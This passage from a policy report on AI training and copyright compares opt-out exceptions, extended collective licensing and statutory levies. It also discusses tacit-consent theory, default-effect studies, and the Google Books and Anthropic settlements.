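| Makes a reservation and excludes her works | Train only with her own permission |

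An owner who sends the CMO an exclusion may think she has refused training, but it has no effect unless she has also reserved her rights under Article 4. Owners who want to be paid must first make the same reservation, which few would guess. The Spanish ministry wanted all owners to share in the income from AI, but its scheme could not have paid owners who had made no reservation.

A legislator could remove both problems by making an exclusion count as a reservation and by letting owners mark a reservation as open to licensing. The opt-out registry that the EU is considering could record both choices. Developers would then know which reserved works a CMO could offer them. Owners who reserved their rights before the change would need time to update their entries.

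ECL can also license uses that Article 4 does not cover, such as keeping a corpus longer than mining requires, sharing it with a partner or letting a chatbot quote from it. The Danish expert group wants the EU to replace Article 4 with a rule of explicit consent if opt-outs have not improved by the end of 2026. Developers would then need a licence even for works whose owners had said nothing, and an extended licence could cover most of the web, provided some CMO could show that it represented the people who write it.

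### The Australian proposal

Australia has no general TDM exception, so the clash with Article 4 does not arise there. Screenrights is an Australian CMO that collects payments when educators, governments and retransmission services use film and television. In *Extended Collective Licensing*, it argues that ECL would give small rightholders fees and terms for AI uses that are impractical to license one by one. Owners who preferred to manage their own rights could deal directly with developers or withhold their works from training.

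The extension would need authorisation, through a process similar to the one Australia's competition regulator applies to collecting societies such as APRA, the music society. Screenrights also surveyed its members and found that, among those open to licensing AI developers, there was a clear gap between their willingness and the resources or ability they thought they had to do it. This is a good argument for collective licensing in general, but weaker support for extending a licence, because the survey covered members and not the non-members the extension would bind.

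Screenrights calls ECL a "voluntary framework", which is true for owners who know about it. Screenrights would be a natural candidate to sell such licences, so it has an interest in the outcome. It is open about its other motive, a fear that technology companies will revive their demand for a TDM exception if the industry cannot offer a workable licence. Leaked Australian government slides on opt-outs give that fear some basis.

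### National licences for global models

An Article 12 licence covers only one country, so whether it applies depends on where the copying takes place, not where the author lives. A developer that downloads, stores and trains on its whole corpus in Finland could in principle rely on a Finnish licence, even for Portuguese novels. But the Finnish CMO would have to be representative for that type of work in Finland, and few Portuguese novelists have given it a mandate. A developer that spreads these steps across data centres in several countries would need a licence in each country.

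Developers can also avoid an expensive Danish licence by training in a country without one, or in the United States, and still offer the model to Danes. A small country that introduces ECL on its own may therefore collect fees mainly from domestic public institutions and start-ups.

Lawmakers have precedents for cross-border licences. EU law allows a licence for out-of-commerce works to cover use by heritage institutions in any member state. The 2014 directive provides for multi-territorial licences for online music, although Wolters Kluwer cites reports by the European Commission and the German justice ministry that found the potential of these licences underused. The Danish expert group suggests global or multinational licences and a way for countries to recognise each other's arrangements for non-members. Recognition would need a common standard for how representative a licensing organisation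 must be, or developers would seek licences in the country with the weakest test.

A full solution would be an EU-wide extended licence, but EU lawmakers would have to amend the 2019 directive and decide who could represent a field across all the member states.

### Exclusion after training

The Spanish draft required developers to stop using an excluded work within ten working days, but did not explain how this applied to a model already trained on it. Nobody can reliably remove a single work from a trained model without retraining. If "use" included running the model, one illustrator's request to exclude her drawings could have forced a developer to withdraw a product. If it meant only new copying, the developer could have kept selling a model trained on those drawings.

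Under Norway's agreement, owners may exclude their works before it takes effect or later, but a later exclusion affects only future training. Rightholders can also list items for removal from the corpus, for example because of defamation or copyright infringement, and the library must delete them at quarterly reviews. Even if the parties end the agreement, models that the library has already trained and shared stay in circulation.

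This rule is workable, but it makes the time before training much more important. An owner who hears of the licence a month late can still protect her next article but has lost control of everything she wrote before. Two weeks' notice, as in Spain, is far too short. The six months that EU law requires before a library puts out-of-commerce works online would be a better model, and a developer planning a large training run could usually wait that long.

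The library considers it essential that the corpus left after exclusions is representative in volume, language, genre and period, and it can renegotiate or leave the agreement if this changes.

### When a model repeats what it learned

A licence to copy works for training does not necessarily cover a chatbot that outputs them. The Spanish draft covered only reproductions and extractions, so it gave developers no right to communicate a work to the public. Under the Munich court's reasoning in the GEMA case, which Vislie (2026) reviews in *AI-trening*, a Spanish licence might have protected a developer whose model stored song lyrics in its weights, but not once the model gave those lyrics to a user.

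Extending the licence to outputs would close this gap, but Wolters Kluwer warns that it could interfere disproportionately with exclusive rights. A non-member who might tolerate statistical analysis of her poems would find that a CMO had also licensed a chatbot to publish them. The Nordic music societies want to license every stage, and Stim's *Position on licensing of generative AI* covers training, the service itself and the use of its output. This makes sense for music because the societies already license public performance. Non-members who write poetry or journalism would more easily accept a narrower licence that covers accidental short passages, together with a duty to filter longer ones.

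A majority of the Danish expert group proposes a more radical change, in which the law would treat offering an AI system as making the content it was trained on available to the public. A company would then need a licence wherever it offered the service, so it could no longer avoid European fees by training in Texas. But the rule would also cover a model that never reproduces a sentence of its training data, which stretches the usual meaning of making a work available.

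Distribution also creates a problem for Norway's open models. The library can license training and publication under Norwegian law, but anyone in Germany can download the models. If a German court found passages by a Norwegian non-member in the weights, the extended licence would not help the German user, because it has no legal effect outside Norway.

### Paying twice

A developer that has bought a newspaper group's archive directly may have to pay for it again through an extended licence covering the whole press. The simplest remedy is to deduct the articles it has already licensed. If a CMO charges €10 million for 5 million articles and the developer has already licensed 2 million of them, the fee should fall to €6 million, assuming the articles are worth the same on average. The developer would have to show the CMO which articles its direct deals cover, but many of those deals are confidential.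 An independent auditor could compare the developer's list with the CMO's without disclosing the terms of the deals.

The Spanish draft allowed direct licences alongside extended ones but had no rule on deductions. Norway's fixed annual fee makes calculating deductions unnecessary because there is one buyer and a defined set of newspapers. Either side can ask to renegotiate if there is a change in the assumptions behind the price.

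If a publisher has sold exclusive training rights, the CMO could sell the same permission to the buyer's competitors unless someone excludes the publisher's works. News publishers and stock image companies often sign exclusive deals, so they would probably be the first to leave an extended licence, which would then lose some of the works that developers most want.

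## When does silence count as consent?

Opt-out exceptions and extended collective licences both let a developer use the works of people who have said nothing. Some defenders of these rules treat that silence as agreement. Philosophers have argued for centuries over the same inference in John Locke's claim that people who stay in a country silently consent to its government.

### The boardroom test

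The American philosopher A. John Simmons rejected Locke's argument but thought silence can sometimes be real consent. In one of his examples, which Edward retells, a company chairman announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday at 8 a.m. instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and the members have thereby agreed to the change as fully as if each had said yes.

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, sets conditions for reading silence this way:

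- People know that someone is asking for their consent and that silence will count as giving it.
- They have a definite and reasonable time to object, and they know how to object and when the time runs out.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences.

If a board member has dozed off, the chairman cannot infer from her silence that she agrees. If he asks members to object by cutting off an arm, as in one of Simmons's variations, they will keep quiet whatever they think.

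Joseph Raz, another philosopher of law and politics, used a stricter definition, quoted in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*. He counted silence as consent only if the person believes that staying silent will change what someone else may do. Novelists who have never heard of the EU's opt-out exception don't believe this, so their silence is not consent. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, is much more permissive and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. On that view, the silence of most website owners would count. But Cíbik is writing about governments, which people can hardly fail to notice, while an article in a copyright directive is easy to miss.

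### Reservations and exclusions

The weakest point of Article 4, the opt-out exception, is that owners may not know about it. The article does not require anyone to tell them that the rule exists or that a company plans to copy their works. A newspaper's silence can express consent because its lawyers know the rule, but an illustrator who has never heard of robots.txt does not consent by staying silent. Liu and colleagues found that 59% of the artists they surveyed had never heard of robots.txt.

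One could argue that owners accept the web's rules by publishing there, as a chess player accepts the rules of chess by sitting down to play. IAPSS's *Tacit consent individual will and political obligation* answers a similar argument about governments by pointing out that a player takes a definite step to join the game. A photographer who knows about Article 4 and posts a picture today takes such a step, but much of what developers train on went online before the EU adopted the rule in 2019.

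Extended licensing makes authors more likely to know about a use because Article 12 requires publicity before the use begins. Publicity still falls short of the standard in *Soulier and Doke*, where the court required that each author be informed. A CMO could come much closer to that standard by writing to the non-members it can find.

Timing also favours extended licences. They have a start date, so a CMO can announce a deadline for keeping works out of the first training run. Notice as short as that in Spain's draft decree would fail Simmons's test, but several months would probably pass it. Under Article 4, nobody tells owners when a crawler will visit or when training will start. A developer may copy a photographer's picture the day after she posts it, before she has found the opt-out setting.

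Some copyright owners can object more easily than others. Someone who runs her own server can add a line to robots.txt in a minute, but someone whose host does not let her edit the file cannot object that way. Writing to Kopinor is also easy, but a novelist who sells across Europe might have to write to a society in every country that allows extended licences.

The last condition causes the least trouble. An owner who leaves an extended licence gives up a fee that may be only a euro, and a site that blocks Google's crawler label for AI training keeps its place in search results. Some artists do face a penalty, because their host offers no way to object, so they would have to leave the site where clients find them.

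An extended licence could therefore meet all four conditions for many professional authors if the CMO announced it early and wrote to non-members. Article 4 meets them for large publishers but for few other rightsholders.

### What people do with a default

Experiments on defaults, the options that apply to people who do nothing, give reasons to doubt that silence shows even roughly what people want. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group read that they had moved to a state where nobody was a donor without signing up, and could keep or change their non-donor status. A second group read that everyone was a donor unless they opted out. A third had no default and had to choose.

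| Default | Agreed to be donors |
|---|---|
| Not a donor (opt-in) | 42% |
| Donor (opt-out) | 82% |
| None | 79% |

The study assigned people to groups at random, so the 40-point gap means that at least four in ten would have given a different answer under the other default. Participants could change the default with one click. A copyright owner who has to find and edit a file on a server to opt out has a much better reason for doing nothing.

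The same paper reports that between 4% and 28% of people counted as donors in Denmark, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands, which had opt-in systems. In six of the seven opt-out countries, at least 98% did. These countries differ in other ways, and counting as a donor isn't the same as donating, since doctors in many places still ask the family. But telling people about a choice doesn't mean that they will make it. The Dutch government sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, and still only 27.5% of people counted as donors.

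In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues repeated the 2003 organ donation experiment and an older one about health surveys, with 1,920 people across two samples, according to a poster by Chandrashekar (2020). The default still affected organ donation choices, but less than in 2003. In the health survey experiment, the wording of the question mattered and the default did not. A web host that labels its switch "block AI training" may therefore get different results from one that writes "allow AI training". A 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies with about 74,000 participants and found a large average effect of defaults, about enough to raise the share choosing an option from 50% to 77%, though it varied a great deal between studies.

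In the organ donation experiment, the group without a default is the most useful one for copyright. Its consent rate was close to the opt-out group's, so treating silence as a yes would have matched what most people said when asked. Opt-in understated their willingness by a wide margin, and a supporter of opt-outs can fairly argue that opt-in rules may also understate copyright holders' willingness to allow AI training.

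In the ALCS survey, however, only 48% said yes to a licence for AI training, and most of the others were unsure. Treating silence as consent would have been wrong or premature for about half of these writers, and treating it as refusal would have been wrong for the other half.

### The Google Books settlement

American courts have had to decide how far silence can bind authors in class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. If the parties settle and the judge approves, the settlement binds every class member who has not opted out.

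In 2004 Google began scanning books from major research libraries without asking the copyright owners, and it showed short excerpts in search results. Authors and publishers sued in 2005. Under the amended settlement proposed in 2009, Google would have paid at least $60 for each book it had already scanned. It could also have sold access to out-of-print books until an owner told it to stop, passing 63% of the revenue to owners through a new registry. Google would have needed permission to show books that were in print, but not for "non-display uses" such as indexing and internal research. Training a language model would probably have counted as a non-display use.

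The parties sent more than 1.26 million notices in 36 languages. About 6,800 class members opted out, and most of the roughly 500 submissions to the court opposed the deal. Judge Denny Chin (2011), in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*, accepted that the notice was adequate and that a digital library would benefit many people. He still refused to approve the settlement, mainly for these reasons:

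- The authors had sued over scanning and snippets, and the deal would have released claims about selling whole books, which Google had never done.
- The named plaintiffs did not represent everyone. Many academic authors preferred free access, and neither side had much reason to look for missing owners, since every unclaimed book was one more for Google to sell.
- Congress, not private parties, should decide who looks after unclaimed books.
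- Only Google would have had the right to use those books, which would have given it something close to a monopoly.

Laboratorium's *Inside Judge Chin's Opinion* (2011) describes the underlying question as how far a class can give up claims over the defendant's future conduct. Chin acknowledged that many class members never respond in any class action. Ordinarily they lose a claim for past harm, but in this case, he wrote, they would have granted Google a licence for future use "by their silence".

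One objector wrote about her grandfather, who had published his own memoir and then died. Google would have found no publisher and treated the book as an orphan, although his three daughters knew they owned the rights. Google answered that owners could withdraw a book at any time. Chin replied that copyright law should not make owners responsible for coming forward, and that many would not know to do so. He urged the parties to switch to an opt-in settlement.

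Google won the authors' lawsuit over its book scanning in 2013 because Judge Chin found the scanning and snippets to be fair use, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. The authors got no payment for the scanning, and Google got no right to sell their out-of-print books.

### The Anthropic settlement

The $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* covers only past conduct. Anthropic had downloaded pirate collections holding about seven million works, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The settlement includes 482,460 of them, all books with a timely US registration. Owners of the others, many of them foreign, keep their claims.

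The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) reports that the administrator wrote to 594,945 possible class members. The notices that did not bounce covered 99.5% of the books in the settlement. The administrator also placed advertisements that appeared 100 million times. Only 350 valid opt-outs arrived on time, covering 1,802 books. By 16 April 2026, claimants had asked for payment on 440,490 books, 91.3% of the total.

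On 19 March, eleven days before the deadline, Writer Beware's count stood at 264,809 books, or about 55%. Treating silence that day as a lack of interest would have been wrong for more than 175,000 books.

The final claims rate is weaker evidence about authors than it seems, because a book counts as claimed even if only its publisher filed. In September Writer Beware listed 23 publishers that had claimed the whole payment for books still in print, and the Authors Guild reported that some had done so by mistake. A single owner could also opt a book out for everyone who shared its copyright.

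For the owners of the remaining 40,000 or so books, silence meant no payment and no right to sue over the past copying, as the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website warned. Their silence did not give Anthropic permission to train on the books, and the $1.5 billion settlement included no licence for future use. The release covers the copying of their books before 25 August 2025, but not later conduct or anything Anthropic's models produce. Some objectors wanted the settlement to include a licensing scheme, but the judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, held that this went beyond the case.

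She also had to decide whether to accept late opt-outs. A woman named Esquivel, who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish, learned of the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline. She said she could not understand the notice and nobody had provided a Spanish version. The judge let her opt out, along with her nephew and co-author, who had never received a notice. The judge refused Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, because the administrator had sent three notices to his correct address. She did not cite Simmons, but her rulings came close to his conditions, because she excused people who had not known or understood in time and treated silence as binding only for Passman, who had.

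The settlement has taken effect, and PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) reports that works whose claimants agree on how to split the money are paid first. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2026) reports that the first payments, $2,203.56 a book or about 70% of the total, were due in the week of 23 November. The rest will follow once Anthropic makes its final payment, which it owes within 30 days of its mid-November stock market listing. Two law firms that got no share of the lawyers' fees have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

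### Does a default need consent at all?

A supporter of opt-outs can concede that most silent owners have not consented and still defend the rule. Governments do not ask each citizen to agree to taxes, or each author to agree to the exceptions that let critics quote her. These laws bind people because a legislature adopted them by a fair procedure for a public purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several theories of political authority that do not rest on consent. On a related view, a state may coerce people without their consent if that is the only way to secure vital benefits and the burden on each person is reasonable.

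Simmons's own conclusions support this argument. He thinks hardly anyone has consented to their government, even tacitly. If nearly every law fails his test, a copyright rule that fails it is not unusual.

Asking owners properly is expensive, which also counts in favour of treating silence as consent by default. The administrator of the Anthropic settlement expected to spend about $15 million, or $31 a book, on notices and claims. At that rate, if 10 million works were as easy to trace as registered books, the process would cost $310 million, excluding payments to owners.

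Chin's opinion fits the argument well. He thought Congress should decide whether to create a scheme for unclaimed books, which leaves open that Congress could have adopted one much like Google's. On that reading, the settlement lacked legitimacy because elected lawmakers hadn't set its terms, as they did for extended licensing under Article 12.

A procedure that treats silence as consent has to be fair to everyone it binds, including people who had little part in making it. An American blogger whose posts a developer copies under Article 4, for example, has no vote in the EU. Supervision can also protect owners who stay silent. *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (Authors Alliance, 2026) reports that the lawyers in the Anthropic case asked for $187.5 million in fees and the judge awarded about $100 million. That left more for class members who would never have objected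 themselves. Article 4 provides no such supervisor, and under extended licensing the role falls to whichever authority approves the collective management organisation (CMO), if the country has one.

The public benefit is also clearer when a university mines old newspapers than when a company trains a product that competes with the people whose work it copied. The need to treat silence as consent varies too, since a developer can realistically ask Condé Nast for permission but not millions of bloggers.

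The argument also leads to a conclusion that many of its supporters don't want. If a fair procedure and a public benefit are enough, lawmakers don't have to give owners a right to opt out, and could replace it with payment.

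## Could payment replace the right to refuse?

If most owners' silence is not consent, lawmakers could drop the requirement for consent and make AI companies pay instead. Under a statutory licence, owners are paid but cannot refuse. Governments can also collect the money through a levy, which is a charge on a product or on the income from it. Germany's copyright act of 1965 created the first levy system, because nobody could monitor people recording music at home. Buyers of recording devices paid a little extra, and collecting societies shared out the money.

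### Charging for training or for outputs

*The Forgotten Creator* (Geiger and Iaia, 2024) proposes a payment right for training. A company could train commercial generative AI on any protected work without asking, but it would have to share its revenue with the works' authors. Geiger and Iaia's summary of the idea, published by Wolters Kluwer as *Generative AI, Digital Constitutionalism and Copyright*, would replace the Article 4 opt-out with this right and recommends that authors claim through CMOs. It cites as precedent an Italian rule that entitles engineers to fair compensation when someone carries out their original technical projects for profit without permission.

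Geiger and Iaia base their argument for a statutory payment on human rights. People have a right to take part in science and culture, which well-trained AI can serve, and authors have a right to benefit materially from their work. The payment is meant to respect both rights. Infojustice reports that Geiger also thinks the opt-out often fails creators.

*Win-Win* (Senftleben, 2025) would leave training free but require companies to pay part of their revenue once they sold a system whose output could replace human work. A regulator would decide whether a system qualifies by asking whether its output would count as original if a person had made it, without examining each song or picture. The money would go to CMOs, mainly for social and cultural funds that support human authors. A poet whose work no company had copied could therefore receive a grant, whereas she would have no claim under Geiger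 and Iaia's model.

Senftleben also wants the levy to make AI content more expensive and suggests that lawmakers could even set it high enough to offset AI's lower production costs. At that level it would protect authors from competition as well as compensate them.

Senftleben's model has an awkward legal basis, because an AI-generated song may contain nothing that anyone owns. He borrows an answer from Adolf Dietz, a German scholar who argued in 1990 that companies earning money from works whose copyright has expired should pay the community of living authors. The German government had proposed such a right in 1965, but it did not become law.

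Paying institutions instead of individuals has firmer legal support. Austrian law sent half of the levy on private copying to social and cultural institutions, and Amazon challenged the system. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice accepted this kind of indirect payment, provided that the institutions actually benefit the people entitled to the money and treat foreigners equally.

### Open Future's fund

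The think tank Open Future has defended opt-outs in the past, but in *Sharing the Value of AI training* (10 November 2026) it proposes ending them for publicly available content. It now argues that individual licensing cannot cover most of the content that developers train on, however well the market works.

Any company that sells access in the EU to a model trained on public content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that access into a single European fund. The duty would apply wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt, but a company that sold access to an open-source model would have to pay.

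Most of the fund would go to creators and other rightholders through CMOs. Authors and performers would be guaranteed a share of this money and could not sign away their claim to it. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Open Future argues that these bodies look after much of the material that models learn from.

Owners could still keep their works out of training by putting them behind a paywall or another access control. The scheme would not cover those works, so developers would need a licence for them. Owners would also keep their current rights over retrieval.

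Open Future's scheme suits a newspaper with subscribers much better than an illustrator. At present she can show her portfolio to everyone and still opt it out of training. Under the scheme, she would have to put it behind a login to keep it out of training, and new clients might never see it there.

Open Future consulted two AI developers, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, but says the proposal is its own. Mistral, which had called for a European content levy earlier in 2026, has an obvious interest in legal certainty at a predictable price, though that does not make the idea a bad one. Several details remain unsettled, including the size of each share in the fund, the definition of an open model, and how to measure use when a company does not simply sell access, presumably because it builds the model into its own products.

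### The German and Indian proposals

The German government wants to keep the right to refuse and have AI providers pay owners who don't use it. It set out this plan in its reply to the European Commission's copyright consultation. The government has not published the reply, but the news agency dpa reported the main points on 27 November 2026. According to *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026), providers would pay when their systems generate content in the EU that competes with human work.

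The money would go through CMOs to rightholders who let developers train on their works for free. Owners who object would negotiate their own licences, as Warner Music and Universal Music have already done (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*). Germany also wants to make objections easier and let owners check whether developers respect them.

Justice minister Stefanie Hubig said in a speech on 9 November that the German plan focuses on outputs because EU law applies to content generated in the EU, wherever the company trained the model. By contrast, when GEMA sued the music generator Suno, a Munich court applied American law to training in the United States. An owner who sues over training must also prove that the developer used her work, which she can usually do only if the output resembles it. Under the German plan, nobody would have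 to recognise a particular work in the output.

When Article 4 is combined with extended licensing, owners who say nothing receive nothing. The plan would reverse this odd result. It is unclear whether an owner who does nothing would count as having released her works or would first have to register with a CMO. CMOs would gain a large new income to administer, and some had argued for payment on outputs before the government did. Cornelißen found no proof that the government took the idea from them.

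India's proposal gives owners the least choice. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* explains that in December 2025 a committee led by the industry ministry proposed a mandatory blanket licence. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to and would pay royalties set by law. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* adds that the royalties would depend on revenue and go to registered rightholders through collective management organisations. A blogger who had never registered could not refuse the use of their work or collect royalties for it.

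The plan has stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not prepared it by early October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). On 24 July, the Delhi High Court refused to grant the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI. Justice Amit Bansal took the provisional view that OpenAI's training was lawful under an existing exception, and thought that requiring licences from many sources would make language models "economically unviable". Parliament could still introduce royalties, but developers have less reason to accept them while the court's view that they may train for free stands.

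| Proposal | What triggers payment | Can owners refuse training? | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment right for training | Training commercial AI on protected works | No | Authors of the works used |
| Levy on outputs | Selling AI that can replace human work | No | CMO funds for human authors |
| European fund | Selling access to a model trained on public content | Only by restricting access | Creators, other rightholders and public collections |
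| German plan | Generating competing content in the EU | Yes | Rightholders who allow free training |
| Indian plan | Training, with royalties tied to revenue | No | Registered rightholders |

### The EU's copyright review

The Commission has not yet drafted the law that the European proposals are meant to shape. On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution on generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*, 2026). The resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026), calls current opt-out systems "often impractical", but the Parliament does not want to replace them with a statutory licence. According to the Parliament's summary, members opposed any scheme that would give AI providers a global training licence for a flat-rate payment.

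Open Future's fund would charge a percentage of revenue rather than a fixed sum, but it offers developers much the same exchange and would probably meet the same opposition. The German plan fits the resolution better because owners could still refuse. The Parliament did accept payment without a negotiated licence as a stopgap. Until lawmakers adopt reforms, it wanted providers to pay for works that have no licensing market.

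In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission said that it was reviewing the 2019 directive, including the text and data mining exceptions. It promised to look at new measures to make licensing easier and to pay rightholders in a way that respects the market value of their works. This sounds closer to negotiated licences than to a levy, although the Commission ruled nothing out.

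The Commission then held a targeted consultation from 29 September to 3 November. Its *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis* lists AI, online piracy, payments to performers and music producers, and scientific research as the four subjects.

Governments are also pressing for a law. On 17 November, Germany and ten other countries urged the Commission to propose one, according to Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026). *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the group had grown to 15, including France, Poland and Spain, by the culture ministers' meeting three days later. All 15 agree that the EU needs new rules to protect creative works, but they do not necessarily all support Germany's levy. Under its work programme, the Commission is due in the second quarter of 2027 to propose a package that includes copyright. The Parliament and the member states will then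 have to negotiate it.

### Would a statutory licence pass the three-step test?

To pass the three-step test, Article 4 relies on the owner's right to object, which a statutory licence replaces with payment. The Berne Convention expressly lets countries replace permission with payment in a few cases, such as broadcasting, but not for AI training, so a statutory licence for training has to pass the three-step test.

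The first step limits exceptions to certain special cases. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against an American exemption that let many businesses play broadcast music without paying, partly because it covered most bars and restaurants in the country. A licence for every commercial developer to copy every kind of work is also very broad. Its defenders can reply that it serves one defined purpose, and Szpunar accepted training as a special case under Article 4.

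The second step, which forbids conflict with normal exploitation, is the hardest because payment does not usually cure such a conflict. The conference that wrote the test in 1967 gave photocopying as an example. Making a very large number of copies would conflict with normal exploitation, so the law could not permit it. Making fewer copies for use in industrial companies could be acceptable if the law provided for fair payment. Payment therefore counts at the third step, once a use has passed the second.

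Record companies and publishers already sell training licences. If the law let any developer train on the same works at a fixed rate, few would pay more. Defenders of statutory licences can answer that this market exists only because the law is uncertain, so it is weak evidence of normal exploitation. That argument has some merit, but it would also justify almost any exception adopted before a market had time to grow.

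A licence covering all works would therefore probably fail the second step for owners who already sell training rights. It would have a much better chance of passing if it covered only works that nobody could realistically license one by one, such as blog posts and forum comments. Open Future's proposal leaves out paywalled content but would still cover free newspaper articles, which publishers do license.

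The third step requires that the harm to owners not be unreasonable, and a fair rate helps to meet it. Money that goes to funds instead of the owners is weaker compensation, although the Austrian ruling shows that EU law can allow it. Senftleben's levy takes no right away from owners, so it needs no exception, but the free training that comes with it does and has to pass the test. The German plan is probably the safest of these proposals, since it adds payment to Article 4 and keeps the right to object.

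### Control, shares and costs

The most serious objection to statutory payment is that it would not satisfy people who oppose the use itself, such as the writers in the ALCS survey who rejected a licence for AI training.

Supporters of levies reply that refusing developers one at a time achieves little. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, written by an advocate of levies, describes a Dutch language model built with rightholders' agreement. News publishers that contributed their archives receive no money in advance but share half of the model's licence revenue. The author expects the model to earn very little, so their share will be small. Large developers would never agree to such a deal voluntarily, but a statutory right to payment would reach their revenue too. This argument is strong only for owners who mainly want to be paid.

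The amounts would also be somewhat arbitrary, because nobody can measure what one work contributes to a model. Suppose AI companies earn €10 billion a year from model access in the EU and pay 3% into a fund, which gives 30% of the money to public collections and divides the rest equally among 5 million creators:

€10 billion × 3% × 70% ÷ 5 million = €42 each, before costs

At a rate of 1% each creator would get €14, and at 10% they would get €140. There is no market price for judging which rate is right, because owners cannot refuse. Equal payments would favour occasional writers, while payments based on use might favour stars, a risk that Geiger and Iaia acknowledge.

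Pamela Samuelson, an American copyright scholar whom Senftleben quotes, expects high administrative costs and very modest payments. Senftleben replies that a levy would not require calculating the payment due for each work. CMOs could divide the money by type of work and genre, add it to payments they already make, and put much of the rest into cultural projects. This would cut administrative costs, but it would depend on CMOs that have often struggled to pay non-members fairly.

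Samuelson also fears that payment schemes in many countries could make generative AI too expensive to develop, especially for small companies. The German government warns that new rules could raise the price of AI models or limit their availability. Senftleben answers that a company would pay only where it was already earning money. A start-up could afford a share of its revenue much more easily than licences bought before training.

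A charge on revenue, however, would also apply to companies that make a loss. A start-up with sales of €2 million and costs of €3 million would owe €60,000 at a rate of 3%. Lawmakers could exempt each company's first few million euros of revenue, which would cost the fund little if a handful of large companies earned most of the revenue.

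## How do the structures compare on the same set of works?

Suppose a developer wants to train on 1,000,000 works and the law offers only one structure at a time. All of these proportions are illustrative:

- Members of a CMO own 300,000 of the works (30%).
- A representative CMO exists for 600,000 works (60%), including all the members' works.
- Nobody can find the owners of 200,000 works (20%).
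- The owners of 400,000 works (40%) object to training. Their works are spread evenly across every kind of work.
- One objection in four takes effect. The other owners don't know how to object, object too late or in the wrong form, or meet a developer that ignores them.

If the CMO signs up half of its members' works under an opt-in licence, the developer gets 150,000 works, all from willing owners. It misses another 450,000 whose owners would not have objected but never signed anything.

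Under an opt-out exception, 100,000 of the 400,000 objections take effect, so the developer may use 900,000 works. It uses 300,000 of them against their owners' wishes.

Extended collective licensing (ECL) can cover only the 600,000 works for which a representative CMO exists. The owners of 240,000 of these works object, but exclusions take effect for only 60,000. The developer may therefore use 540,000 works, 180,000 of them against their owners' wishes.

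### Why the two shares are equal

The opt-out exception overrides more owners than ECL, but only because it covers more works. In both cases the developer uses one work in three against the owner's wish. If *d* is the share of works whose owners object and *e* is the share of objections that take effect, then:

share used against the owner's wish = *d* × (1 − *e*) ÷ (1 − *d* × *e*)

0.4 × 0.75 ÷ (1 − 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.3 ÷ 0.9 = one third

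Extended collective licensing multiplies both the number of works used and the number used against their owners' wishes by 60%, so the proportion used against their owners' wishes stays the same. Extending a licence therefore improves consent only if owners find it easier to object.

ECL adds payment. The CMO can pay for its members' 270,000 remaining works because it knows who the members are. If one non-member in five claims, it also pays for 54,000 of the other 270,000 works. Payment then covers 324,000 of the 540,000 works (60%), compared with none under the exception. Wolters Kluwer calls ECL "the most balanced compromise", and the example supports that on payment and coverage.

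Better opt-out signals reduce the share of works used against their rightsholders' wishes much more than switching between the exception and ECL does. If three quarters of objections take effect, the exception leaves 700,000 usable works, 100,000 of them used against their rightsholders' wishes, and ECL leaves 420,000, with 60,000 used against their rightsholders' wishes. The share falls from one in three to one in seven under both.

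ECL could still do better than the exception, because a CMO has to publicise a licence before the use begins. If that made half of all exclusions effective, the developer could use 480,000 works, 120,000 of them (one in four) against their owners' wishes. ECL could also do worse, since owners may have to write to a CMO in every country that extends a licence.

Combining the opt-out exception with extended licensing under current EU law could make consent worse. The exception already covers works without a reservation, so an extended licence adds only reserved ones. In the example, 60,000 of the 100,000 reserved works are of a kind that a CMO can license. If the owners of a quarter of these also opt out of the licence, the developer gains 45,000 works, all from people who had already objected. The share of used works whose owners are unwilling rises from 33% to about 37%. The gain is easier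 to defend if those owners reserved their rights only because they wanted to be paid.

### All the structures side by side

An orphan works licence would cover the 200,000 works whose owners nobody can find. At half an hour each, the searches would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of one person's work, if the developer already knows which works are orphans. If it has to check all 700,000 works by non-members, the searches would take 350,000 hours. Missing owners cannot object before the use starts, so 80,000 of the 200,000 works (40%) would be used for training against their owners' wishes. The share is also 40% under a statutory licence, because objections have no effect.

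| Structure | Coverage | Works used against the owner's wish | Who gives permission, and for whom | Treatment of non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in licence | 15% | None | Each owner, or a CMO for owners who gave it a training mandate | Their works stay out, and nobody owes them anything |
| Opt-out exception | 90% | 300,000 | The law, for everyone who makes no valid reservation | They can reserve their rights, but get no notice and no payment |
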